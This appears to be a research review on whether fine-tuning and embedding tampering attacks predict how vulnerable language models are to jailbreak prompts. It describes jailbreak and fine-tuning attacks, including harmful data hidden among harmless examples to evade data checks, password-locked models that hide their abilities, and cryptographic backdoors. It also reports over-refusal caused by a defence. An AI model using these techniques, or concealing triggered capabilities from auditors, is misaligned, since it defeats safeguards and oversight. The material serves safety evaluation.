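Two attacks can make a model equally harmful but work differently inside it. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, each with ten examples. The explicit attack used harmful requests with compliant answers. The identity-shifting attack taught the model to adopt a new identity and begin its replies by introducing itself. A GPT-4 judge scored both attacked models at about 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness, up from about 1 before fine-tuning.

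The team then tested whether the attacked models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. At each layer of the original model, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, and used the resulting direction to classify new requests. In the original model, this classified requests well from about layer 14 onwards. After the explicit attack, accuracy dropped sharply above about layer 19. After the identity-shifting attack, accuracy hardly changed, so the model's activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones even though it answered the harmful ones.

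The attacks had more in common at the first word of the reply. Both raised the scores of openings such as "Here" and "To" by similar amounts. Both also lowered the scores of words such as "Sorry", though the explicit attack lowered them almost twice as much. This fits the finding that fine-tuning mostly changes the first few tokens.

Another test fits this explanation less well. Leong and colleagues forced the attacked models to begin their answers with a refusal. Even with 50 tokens of refusal already written, the models gave about half as many unsafe answers as they did with no forced opening. The Llama base model that Qi and colleagues tested almost stopped giving harmful answers after a handful of such words. The two teams used different requests and judges, but the gap is large. This suggests that fine-tuning attacks don't just remove the safeguard and restore the base model, but also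 train in a tendency to comply, which a prompt can't do.

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) also found that different attacks changed the same models in different ways. In Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewards them, and removing the refusal direction all brought harmfulness close to its maximum. Removing the direction suppressed a local feature. Reinforcement learning kept the model's internal separation of safe and unsafe requests but changed what the model did with them. Fine-tuning caused broad changes that were hard to repair.

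Prompt attacks also differ from one another. *HARC* (2026) measures separate signals for harmfulness and refusal while a model reads a prompt. DAN, a role-play jailbreak, suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR did nearly the reverse, and CodeAttack suppressed both, which made its prompts resemble harmless ones. Only CodeAttack behaves as Jain and colleagues' artificial experiments would predict. Under DAN and PAIR, both signals came back strongly once the model began its answer, too late to stop it from answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise finds that a model's internal sign of harmfulness grows clearer deep into a harmful answer if the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn are inserted.

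None of these studies measured correlations across many models, so they don't contradict the correlations that Che and colleagues found. Prompt attacks can work in different ways and still correlate at 0.78 or more if the training methods tested so far strengthen or weaken all the relevant parts of the safeguard together. A new defence could weaken the correlation by changing only one part. For example, if a developer made a model much better at recognising harmful requests but didn't change how it chooses its opening words, an attack on recognition would start to fail while an attack on the opening still worked. Test results from one attack would then be a poor predictor of results from the other.

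### Jailbreaks as training data

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) report a more direct link between prompts and fine-tuning in *Jailbreak-Tuning*. They took known jailbreak texts, added each to harmful training examples, and fine-tuned commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the result. To get past the companies' checks on training data, they hid 100 harmful examples among about 4,900 harmless ones. At test time, they added the same jailbreak text to new harmful requests and scored the answers with StrongREJECT.

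Jailbreaks that worked better as prompts on the untouched model also tended to work better as training data, even when the researchers excluded those that scored zero as prompts. They suggest using prompts to search for strong attacks, which takes few resources, and then using those attacks in fine-tuning. But they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that were strong as prompts alone, and they don't know why adding a jailbreak to the training data helps so much.

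However, this result shows only that, on a given model, more effective jailbreak prompts also make better fine-tuning data. An evaluator needs to know whether models more vulnerable to prompts are also more vulnerable to fine-tuning, which the result doesn't show. Part of the correlation could also arise because the fine-tuned model receives the same jailbreak at test time.

Some of the team's other results suggest that the link is weak. Training GPT-4o on plain harmful examples gave a StrongREJECT score of about 0.35. Adding a harmless style instruction to both the examples and the test requests raised the score to 0.7 or more. Such instructions aren't jailbreaks and don't target the safeguards, so they would rank near the bottom in a test of prompts alone. The effect was inconsistent in Llama and Qwen models.

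### Training strength as a rival explanation

The attacks might also agree only because checkpoints with more unlearning had lost more knowledge, leaving more for every attack to recover. This agreement can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Two unlearning methods, A and B, each produce three checkpoints, and the numbers are the points of accuracy each attack recovers.

| Training | Prompts, A | Tampering, A | Prompts, B | Tampering, B |
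|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Medium | 6 | 20 | 8 | 16 |
| Heavy | 10 | 30 | 12 | 26 |

Across the six models, vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to tampering correlate at 0.86. Yet at every level of training, method B leaves models more vulnerable to prompts and less vulnerable to tampering than the other method does. A developer who compared equally trained models and trusted the tampering result would always choose the method that leaves models more vulnerable to prompts.

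Partial correlation removes the effect of a third quantity, here the amount of training z, from the correlation between prompt results x and tampering results y:

$$r_{xy\cdot z}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

In the example, the correlation is −1. On real checkpoints, z could be the accuracy a model lost during unlearning. If the correlation stayed clearly positive, some models would have weaker safeguards than others with the same amount of suppression, as the shared-safeguard explanation requires. If it fell to zero, the developer would learn little more from tampering than how far training had gone, which an accuracy test already shows.

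Che and colleagues' regressions don't settle this, although they held out a whole unlearning method at a time. Each held-out method still contributed eight checkpoints with different amounts of training, and a regression that tracked only the amount of training would predict the results for those checkpoints fairly well. The refusal-trained models that Beyer and colleagues compared are better in this respect, since many came from different developers. But developers also differ in how much effort they put into safety, which may have the same effect.

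The two explanations are sometimes compatible. Jain and colleagues varied the strength of one safeguard by scaling a single weight change, and robustness to jailbreaks increased with the safeguard's strength. If training works this way, its strength and the thickness of a shared barrier are the same thing. Tampering might then still help a developer decide when to stop training, but it wouldn't help her choose between two methods trained to the same point.

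*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares models trained the same way in separate pre-training runs and finds that they refuse different prompts, so vulnerability to particular jailbreaks varies even when training doesn't. The study also removed each model's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. This tampering doubled vulnerability to plain harmful requests in all twelve models, which suggests that the safeguard has a similar weak point in each, as the shared-safeguard explanation predicts. But a weakness that every model has can't show which model a particular jailbreak will break. Tampering could help predict that only if the models it harmed most were also the ones vulnerable to the most jailbreaks.

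## When tampering overstates the danger from prompts

The RR model that Che and colleagues tested answered 66% of the hazardous biology questions correctly after the best tampering attack and 28% after the best prompt attack. If no prompt can do much better than 28%, a developer who trusts the tampering result may hold back a safe model or add unnecessary safeguards.

### Vectors that match no text

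An embedding attack produces vectors, but a chatbot's user can enter only text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, tried to convert an attack vector into text. They attacked reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They optimised a single vector, placed before the question, to make words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely at the end of each step. With this vector, R1-Llama, an eight-billion-parameter model, was still reasoning at the 4,000-token limit on all 50 school maths problems they tried, compared with 2% without it.

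They then replaced the vector with the embedding of the nearest real token, and the effect disappeared. They attributed this to the rounding moving the vector further than the attack could tolerate. To make the attack more tolerant, they added random noise to the vector during optimisation. The optimisation worked even with noise ten times the usual spread of values in the embedding table, but rounding still destroyed the effect. Rounding every 300 steps and continuing from the result didn't help, and neither did other measures of distance. Finally, they overwrote a rare token's embedding with their vector, so that typing the token triggered the attack. This changes the weights, so it isn't a prompt attack on the original model.

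These failures show that the nearest token doesn't work, but they don't rule out other text. A search such as GCG chooses tokens by their effect on the output, and a distant token may have more effect than a near one. A tester could try every token in the vocabulary at a single position. With 128,000 tokens, that would take five times as many forward passes per problem as the longest GCG run by Che and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues don't report trying it. Even if every token failed, a longer text might produce the same behaviour in another way. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier attack that makes the model reason for longer by hiding decoy problems in material it reads, though they say it can't make the model reason forever. Their own attack aims at endless reasoning, so it's uncertain how far the result applies to harmful answers.

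Mishra and colleagues found a similar problem when they added a fixed vector to a model's activations at every position. An algorithm that normally recovers a prompt from its activations found no match for the altered ones, as expected from their theorem, which rules out an exact match. A prompt assembled from the nearest tokens didn't produce the altered model's answers, and prompts containing many example answers didn't reproduce the altered activations.

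*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest mismatch between vectors and text. The attack slightly altered the vectors that represent the harmful request itself instead of adding new ones. Every altered vector stayed closer to its original token than to any other, so rounding to the nearest token always gave back the original request word for word. Safety-trained models usually refuse that plain request, yet the attack drew harmful answers to 72 to 79% of AdvBench requests on four small chat models.

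A conservative estimate only needs to be at least as high as the harm that the worst prompt can elicit, however that prompt works, so the vectors don't need to match any text. But projection failures do undermine the stronger inference that a successful vector shows that a prompt of similar strength exists. On the same four models, the better of two text attacks succeeded on at most 38% of requests, and rounding the vectors can't show whether stronger prompts exist.

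### Answers that come from the attacker

An optimised vector can also carry information into the model. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker can dictate this way. He optimised the activations of a few input tokens so that a model would continue with exactly the text he had chosen. The longest continuation he could force grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations he controlled:

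$$t_{\max}=\kappa\,a$$

Here a is the number of controlled tokens and κ is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate with each one. Controlling one token was enough to dictate about 100 output tokens, and in some cases Fort dictated up to 1,000. The paper's later version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), presents such laws as upper bounds on how susceptible models are to attack.

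An attacker who can dictate 100 tokens can easily dictate the letter that answers a multiple-choice question, so Che and colleagues made their attacks universal. Their embedding attack alters only the vectors for a fixed sentence that introduces the biology questions, and they optimise these vectors on 64 questions. If the vectors only encoded the 64 correct letters, accuracy on new questions would stay near 25%, the same as guessing. The same would happen if the vectors made the model always answer C, assuming that the correct letters are evenly spread. A large gain on new questions therefore has to come from something in the model that separates right options from wrong ones.

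An attack may raise a model's score on biology questions without drawing on knowledge of biology. If the correct option tended to be the longest, for example, an attack could raise the score by making the model prefer long options. A tester could check for this by rewriting the wrong options to similar lengths. The estimate from a universal attack can also be lower than what a tailored prompt would achieve.

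For open-ended requests, the target text matters more. If the attacker optimises a vector to produce a full set of harmful instructions, the output only repeats what the attacker wrote. Attackers usually choose a short agreeing opening instead and let the model write the rest. Li, Fung and colleagues did this separately for each request, and sometimes added the start of a numbered list or a title. Some of the answers were just an agreeing sentence and a list of chapter headings.

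Searching for refusal phrases would count such answers as successes. The same study tested an earlier attack that adds optimised vectors after the request. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 83% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, but two language model judges agreed that only 18% were harmful.

### Knowledge that comes from the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can teach a model facts it didn't know. If a model improves on hazardous biology when it is fine-tuned after unlearning, the attack may have restored suppressed knowledge, taught it again, or both. Only the suppressed knowledge matters for predicting whether prompts will succeed. A user could paste a biology paper into a prompt, but the model would then be repeating information the user already had.

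The choice of training text helps to separate the two. Che and colleagues fine-tuned these models in nine settings, four using papers about hazardous topics, four using harmless biology papers and one using Wikipedia articles. Three of the settings, one for each kind of text, are otherwise identical. Each trains a LoRA adapter on 400 extracts for 50 steps at the same learning rate.

A gain after training on hazardous papers is the hardest to interpret, because those papers are the most likely to teach the tested facts. Harmless biology papers should teach fewer of them, but there could be some overlap because the benchmark's questions cover precursors to dangerous knowledge and closely related topics. Wikipedia articles should teach almost none, so a large gain from them is the best evidence that the model already had the knowledge. A small gain from Wikipedia would be harder to interpret,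 because the unlearning had used similar text to preserve the model's other abilities. The models should therefore still have handled such text well, so further training on it may have done little to reverse the suppression.

A control model would help more. The tester would fine-tune a model that had never learned the hazardous material, using the same text and the same number of steps, and subtract its gain:

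$$\text{elicited gain}\approx\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}-\Delta_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose an unlearned model improved from 26% to 66% and a control improved from 25% to 31%. Teaching would then account for about six of the 40 points. This isn't exact, since an unlearned model may relearn faster because of related knowledge it kept, and subtracting the control's gain counts this advantage as elicited knowledge. That is reasonable for judging whether unlearning removed the knowledge, but it may overestimate what prompts can do, because there may be no prompt that can use the remaining traces.

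Che and colleagues didn't run this control, which would be expensive. It requires a model similar to the unlearned one in size and general ability that has never seen the hazardous material. A developer could build one by filtering that material out of the pre-training data, but for an existing model this means repeating pre-training, the most expensive stage. A cheaper check is to split the tested facts into two unrelated groups, fine-tune on one and test on the other. If the model improves on the second group, fine-tuning can't have taught it those facts, unless the groups overlap.

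*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how many bits of information about a task training stores in the weights. It argues that accuracy alone can't separate teaching from eliciting, because accuracy improves with more data in both cases. A simplified calculation shows why counting bits could work. Picking the right answer from four equally likely options takes two bits, so teaching a model the answers to 400 unrelated questions takes about 800. If the model already knows the answers and suppresses them, one small change could restore all 400, and the information needed wouldn't grow with the number of questions. The paper develops the measure partly through toy models, so it's less clear how well it would work on a real unlearned model.

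The large gains from a single fine-tuning step on harmless biology papers suggest that the step mostly elicited knowledge the model still had. It used 64 extracts of up to 512 tokens each, at most about 33,000 tokens in total, which is very little text from which to learn the answers to a quarter of a benchmark. The longer runs on hazardous papers are more likely to have retaught the model what it had lost, and they count towards the result that Che and colleagues use as a conservative estimate. Relearning matters much less for models trained only to refuse, since their knowledge was never suppressed.

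### When every model gets a high score

If an attack breaks every model, its results can't be used to tell which one is safer against prompts. The TamperBench attacks of Hossain and colleagues came close to breaking every model. All 21 had a worst score above 0.74, and among ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters, the worst scores all lay between 0.86 and 0.90.

Published defences made little difference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst score of 0.88, and a version protected by CRL, which extends the Circuit Breakers technique, had 0.87. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model got only 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while the unprotected model got about 45%. The team also applied seven defences to each of three models, then attacked them. Four of the defences left both chat models within 0.04 of their unprotected scores, averaged over the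 deliberately harmful attacks.

These results are discouraging for anyone who publishes a model's weights. They are much weaker evidence about vulnerability to prompts, because a defence could stop every prompt attack in use and still score 0.87 here.

Part of the similarity between the models' scores comes from the grader. The main scores use a general language model that follows the StrongREJECT instructions. It gave both CRL and the unprotected model an average of 0.85 under the deliberately harmful attacks. A smaller model trained specifically for grading gave CRL 0.70, the unprotected model 0.76 and TAR 0.41, though TAR's low score may partly reflect its loss of ability.

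The scores would have been even less informative without the 10% limit on lost ability, which allowed a model that started at 45% on MMLU-Pro to fall no lower than 40.5%. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit and kept whichever version had the highest harm score, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, which probably left the model too damaged to give useful help. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% also increased the harm scores, so each score depends partly on how much damage the tester allows.

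The limit is hard to apply exactly because a score of 45% on the 560 questions used has a margin of error of about four points either way, almost as large as the permitted fall. Asking the same questions before and after the attack reduces this noise, but with 40 attempts per attack, some damaged models could still pass by luck. The limit is also relative to the model's score before the attack, so TAR, which started at 18%, could pass at about 16%.

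Embedding attacks can cause the same problem. Li, Fung and colleagues attacked four models with two text attacks and two embedding attacks. The earlier embedding attack adds vectors after the request, while their own attacks the request's vectors. The table gives the share of AdvBench requests for which both judges rated the answer harmful.

| Model | Better text attack | Added vectors | Altered request vectors |
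|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 29.0% | 46.2% | 78.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.5% | 49.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5% | 18.3% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.5% | 18.1% | 75.6% |

Altering the request's vectors scored at least 34 points higher than the text attacks on every model, but its scores varied by only seven points across models. These scores correlated at only 0.09 with the better text attack's. Llama-2 was the most vulnerable model to the text attacks but had the lowest score when the request's vectors were altered. Scores from the weaker attack, which adds vectors, correlated at 0.83 with the text attacks' scores, but were lower than theirs on Llama-3.2.

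Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and the contrast does not appear on HarmBench, the other set of requests in the study. There, the stronger attack's scores ranged from 37.5 to 50%, and the two correlations were 0.65 and 0.57. The stronger attack scored higher than both text attacks on all four models, whereas the weaker one underestimated them on two. These results fit the idea that a strong attack becomes uninformative as its scores bunch together.

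Similar averages can also hide differences between models. On AdvBench, the stronger attack got harmful answers from all four models for only 43.5% of the requests, so the models often failed on different ones. It would be useful to know whether text attacks rarely succeed on the requests that the embedding attack can't break. If so, a tester could still learn which requests a model handles safely, even though its average score is similar to the other models'.

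### How loose a bound can be

Someone who favours tampering tests can accept all of this and reply that caution always has drawbacks, just as a building designed for several times its load probably uses more steel than it needs. Overstating the danger may be better than trusting a prompt search that missed the worst prompt.

The answer is reasonable as long as the estimate can still affect a decision. Let L be the harm score of the best prompt found, V the true worst case and U the tampering estimate. If the estimate really is conservative, then

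$$L\le V\le U \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad U-V\le U-L$$

Tampering can overstate the danger from prompts by at most the gap between the tampering result and the best prompt's result. For the RR model, that gap is 38 percentage points, and the worst case is somewhere from 28 to 66%. If a developer will release a model only if its worst case is below 40%, these two tests don't show whether the RR model qualifies. The developer could decide if the tampering result were 35%, which would allow release, or if a prompt had reached 45%, which would rule it out.

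With results like TamperBench's, the tampering test would rarely help a developer decide whether to release a model. At a threshold StrongREJECT score of 0.5, all 21 models would fail, and the developer could have predicted this before running the test. A developer who didn't want to hold back every model would probably drop the rule, so the test would no longer protect anyone.

A developer who chose a model only because it had the lowest tampering score could also end up with a damaged one like TAR.

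Even a loose estimate can rule out one argument for safety, as it did with the claim that the RR model had lost its hazardous knowledge. The developer can still argue that users won't reach that knowledge, for instance because filters around the model stop them, but they need separate evidence for that.

### Tightening the estimate

The safest way to narrow the range between L and U is to search harder for effective prompt attacks. A better prompt attack raises L and leaves U unchanged, so it reduces the possible overstatement without making U less reliable as an upper bound. Every other method lowers U and can push it below V.

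Testers can limit the number of training steps or harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues tried a weaker fine-tuning attack that used at most 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. They also tuned the defences against it. With Booster, which tries to dampen the effect of harmful training, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The full-strength attack hid this difference, because every version scored at least 0.82 under it.

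Fine-tuning was never guaranteed to score at least as high as the worst prompt, and a smaller budget also weakens the bound observed in experiments. With zero steps, the tampered model is the original model, and its score on plain requests can't exceed that of the worst prompt, provided that plain requests count as prompts. With unlimited steps, the attacker can make the model comply with everything. The estimate passes the true worst case somewhere in between, but nobody knows where, and the point probably differs between models. A tester could find the smallest budget that beats the best known prompts on a group of reference models. If three reference models needed 4, 6 and 16 steps, she would use 16, but a new model that needed 20 would then look safer than it is.

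Training only on harmless text removes most of the concern that the attack taught the model harmful knowledge, and should lower the estimate of the danger from prompts. It is a cleaner test of what the model already knew, but a less reliable upper estimate of what prompts can elicit, because it can miss knowledge that a well-chosen prompt would bring out.

Capping the size of an embedding change removes the containment guarantee if the cap excludes the embeddings of real tokens. It may not make the estimate much tighter either, because small changes to vectors aren't necessarily closer to something a user could type than large ones. The attack that altered the request's vectors moved them so little that rounding restored the original text, yet it still scored above 70% on AdvBench. A cap loose enough to allow these changes could exclude every other prompt and still leave the estimate far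 above what text attacks achieve.

The limit on lost ability excludes some tampered models that are too damaged to be dangerous. But Souly and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts also tend to make models less capable. If a prompt lowers a model's ability by 15% and still gets a harmful answer, a 10% limit could exclude a tampered model that behaves in much the same way.

Averaging over several attacks can also separate models better than keeping only the worst result. In TamperBench, the chat version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under the deliberately harmful attacks and the base version averaged 0.84, while their worst scores were 0.85 and 0.89. But an average is not a bound on vulnerability to prompts, and is at best a predictor of it.

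Experiments would have to test whether any of these adjustments improves predictions about prompts. Hossain and colleagues compared the defended models only under tampering, so the large drop that Booster achieved on Qwen3-8B could reflect only resistance to this kind of fine-tuning.

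## When tampering misses weaknesses tied to particular inputs

A tampering score can lead a developer to give up a safe model if it is too high, or to release a dangerous one if it is too low. Some scores have already been slightly too low. The hidden attack from the UK AI Security Institute beat adversarial fine-tuning on five of the 65 unlearned models, Cascade roughly matched adversarial fine-tuning on the refusal-trained models, and a public prompt attack beat it on the model built to comply. The gap could be much larger if a model's weakness depends on something in the input that the tampering attack doesn't reproduce.

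### Models trained against embedding attacks

Developers can train a model to withstand the same kind of attack that testers use. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether the resulting resistance carries over to text. Their method, CAT, runs a ten-step embedding attack on each harmful request x during training. The attack may move each token's vector only a small distance ε, which for Mistral-7B was 5% of the average length of a token embedding. Within that limit, it looks for the change δ that makes a harmful reply ŷ most likely:

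$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

The training then adjusts the weights θ to make a refusal y more likely and the harmful reply less likely, even with that change in place:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)$$

A further term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. The team trained five small chat models this way and attacked them with prompts, using 40 requests from HarmBench. The table shows attack success before and after training, with each request worth 2.5 percentage points.

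| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Training against vectors clearly helped against text attacks, but PAIR still worked as often as before on Phi-3-Mini and nearly as often on Mistral-7B. The cap probably explains this, because it limits the training to vectors close to those of the original request. PAIR's rewritten requests lie far outside that region, whereas GCG keeps the request's wording.

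A variant of the method, CAPO, cut the success rates of all three attacks to zero on Phi-3-Mini. A fourth attack, which puts 64 examples of compliant answers before the request, still succeeded 17.5% of the time. Phrasing also mattered. A version of Zephyr trained on GCG suffixes refused to tell a story when the request began with "Tell me", but explained how to build a bomb when asked politely.

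A tester would have learned little about PAIR's success on these models from an embedding attack. With the cap used in training, the attack was less effective on the trained models than on the originals, so she would have reported an improvement. Without a cap, it made every model produce the target reply, so they would all have seemed equally vulnerable.

Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that robustness carries over from embedding attacks to text attacks. Across versions of Gemma, they found a correlation of 0.99 between resistance to embedding attacks and resistance to GCG. Their reported p value of 0.0075 is consistent with a comparison of only four models. The correlation also does not cover PAIR, the attack that training often failed to stop.

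*MIXAT* (2025) retested CAT with more attacks and larger models, and proposed a training method that combines vectors and text. In half of the training batches, a language model first rewrites each harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, a technique called PAP, and the embedding attack then runs on the rewritten version. In the other half, the attack runs on the plain request. For comparison, *MIXAT* also trained models on rewritten text alone. The table gives the share of 40 HarmBench requests on which at least one of the paper's attacks worked.

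| Model | No defence | Embedding attacks only (CAT) | Rewritten text only | Both (MixAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

On Llama-3-8B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5% but didn't reduce PAIR's (67.5% before, 70% after). Training on rewritten text cut PAP's success rate from 45% to 2.5% but left GCG's at 52.5%. Each kind of training protected the model mainly against similar attacks, and only the combination protected it broadly.

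MixAT's robustness came partly from refusing too much. On Llama-3-8B, compliance with a set of harmless requests that sound harmful fell from 98% to 40%. Training on continuous changes doesn't always leave such large gaps. For a published version of Llama-3-8B that had undergone latent adversarial training, the share was 40%, though the researchers got 67.5% when they retrained it with the public code.

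The correlation between embedding attacks and prompt attacks may weaken once developers train against embedding attacks. Beyer and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 across 33 models, but only some of those models had been trained this way. If most developers adopted such training, a capped embedding attack could end up measuring how closely the developer's training matched the tester's settings.

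MixAT's training method suggests a better test. A tester could start the embedding attack from each of a set R of rewritten requests instead of only from the plain one. Because the attack may also leave the vectors unchanged, its best result can never be lower than that of the best text in R:

$$\max_{x'\in R,\ \|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} h(M,x'+\delta)\;\ge\;\max_{x'\in R}h(M,x')$$

This holds however small the cap is, as long as the tester also scores the unchanged texts. The guarantee does not extend to texts outside R, and *MIXAT* uses the combination for training, not to predict whether new prompts will succeed.

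### Knowledge that arrives with the prompt

Tampering can also fail because the model lacks the knowledge and the prompt supplies it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents likely to contain hazardous biology. The stricter filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

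The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 24,453 biology papers. Two passes through the papers took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, 200 times as many steps as the longest runs by Che and colleagues. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, while models protected by Circuit Breakers lost their protection quickly, even when the fine-tuning text was harmless.

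This result also bears on whether fine-tuning teaches models hazardous knowledge or elicits knowledge they already have. The filtered models provide a kind of control that the experiment on 65 unlearned models lacked. They learned little from 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, which supports the view that the single-step attack on the unlearned models mostly recovered existing knowledge, although the base models differ.

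The filtered models did well on hazardous biology questions when the prompt contained the answer, although the fine-tuning results would suggest that these models are safe. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models performed well, as did the unfiltered model. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and the abstract together.

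Tampering and prompt attacks can also rank safeguards differently. Circuit Breakers protected models better than filtering did when the prompt contained 16 solved example questions, but filtering was far better under fine-tuning. A developer who chose between the two based on resistance to fine-tuning would have picked the one that was weaker against this prompt attack. But filtering was better on average against GCG, so the reversal doesn't apply to prompt attacks in general.

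In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt isn't reasonable if it effectively provides the capability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't. By this definition, a filtered model that reads the answer in an abstract doesn't possess the knowledge, so the fine-tuning test didn't miss a vulnerability.

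The definition is less helpful for a model that can search the web. Its user types an ordinary question, and the software puts the hazardous passage into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such a model would probably add little, because the user could run the search herself. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026) point out that human experts search for specialist information more effectively than novices. The same may be true of models, so a model that knows the field could find passages that a model without that knowledge would miss. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this on large models. If the model without that knowledge searched badly, filtering would still protect against harmful use of the search tool.

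Testers can check for this risk by giving the model the same search tools or passages that users will have, both before and after tampering. But every model in the study failed the test that combined fine-tuning with the abstract, so results after tampering might not distinguish one safeguard from another.

The study also gives a reason to check how a tampering attack raises a score. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for guessing. Latent attacks raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on a version that scored each answer separately, and the team suspects that the attacks taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests. A score below 46% after tampering may therefore reflect no knowledge of biology. Picking the longest option can't by itself explain the 66% that tampering recovered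 from the RR model.

### Passwords

A model may have a harmful capability that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by trying prompts, and fine-tuning could miss the capability too. Greenblatt and colleagues built such models to see what fine-tuning could recover.

They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. On coding problems, for example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated the wrong answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. They also locked models this way on mathematics problems, finding mistakes in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password.

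On tasks that need a long answer, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little information and is easy to memorise. When the task was finding mistakes in code, performance rose quickly but never reached its level with the password. Fine-tuning can work without the password because it changes what the model does when the password is absent.

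The researchers also gave some models a different password for each topic, then fine-tuned them on 512 examples from one topic. This usually unlocked the other topics about as well as training on all of them did, although results for MMLU varied by topic. Testers may therefore not need examples of the exact behaviour they fear, which helps because they may not know what it is.

These models had learned the lock late, through fine-tuning, which might have made it easy to remove. To test this, the team trained very small transformers from scratch with the lock already in the data. All of them could still be unlocked, though it took two to four times as many examples. This is the best evidence that a trigger alone doesn't defeat tampering.

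Greenblatt and colleagues compared fine-tuning with ordinary prompts, so their study doesn't show that it beats the best prompt attacks. They say their models are poorly suited to testing jailbreaks because they made no special effort to make the models resistant. They also note that a developer who wanted to deceive an auditor could combine a password with training against fine-tuning, which they didn't try. The hidden skill may also have been unusually easy to bring out, because the team had specifically trained the models to perform well at the task.

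### Triggers protected by cryptography

A backdoor trigger built with cryptography can, in principle, be infeasible to bypass. Draguns and colleagues proposed backdoors of this kind for language models in 2024.

A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a long number. Computing the number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it. Suppose someone alters a model's weights so that the model hashes the last few tokens of the prompt and switches to harmful behaviour if the result matches a stored number. An auditor with full access to the weights could read the stored number but couldn't work out which tokens produce it.

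Tampering could still defeat this simple version. Some activation in the model signals whether the numbers match, and a latent attack could set it directly without knowing the trigger. Fine-tuning could do the same by strengthening the path that leads to the harmful behaviour. The password-locked models are easy to unlock for much the same reason, since the hidden skill is already usable and only the condition for using it has to change.

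The stronger version removes the switch. The builder encrypts the harmful instructions with the trigger as the key and puts only the encrypted form into the weights. When the trigger tokens appear, the model uses them to decrypt the instructions, which it then follows. Without the key, the encrypted instructions look like random numbers, and an attacker can't reveal them by setting an activation. Gradient descent doesn't help either, because a nearly correct key gives a result as useless as any other wrong key, so nothing indicates that the search is getting closer.

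Someone who holds the key needs only one prompt to use it, but guessing the key would take too long. If it is eight tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 7 × 10^40 possibilities, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 2 × 10^21 years.

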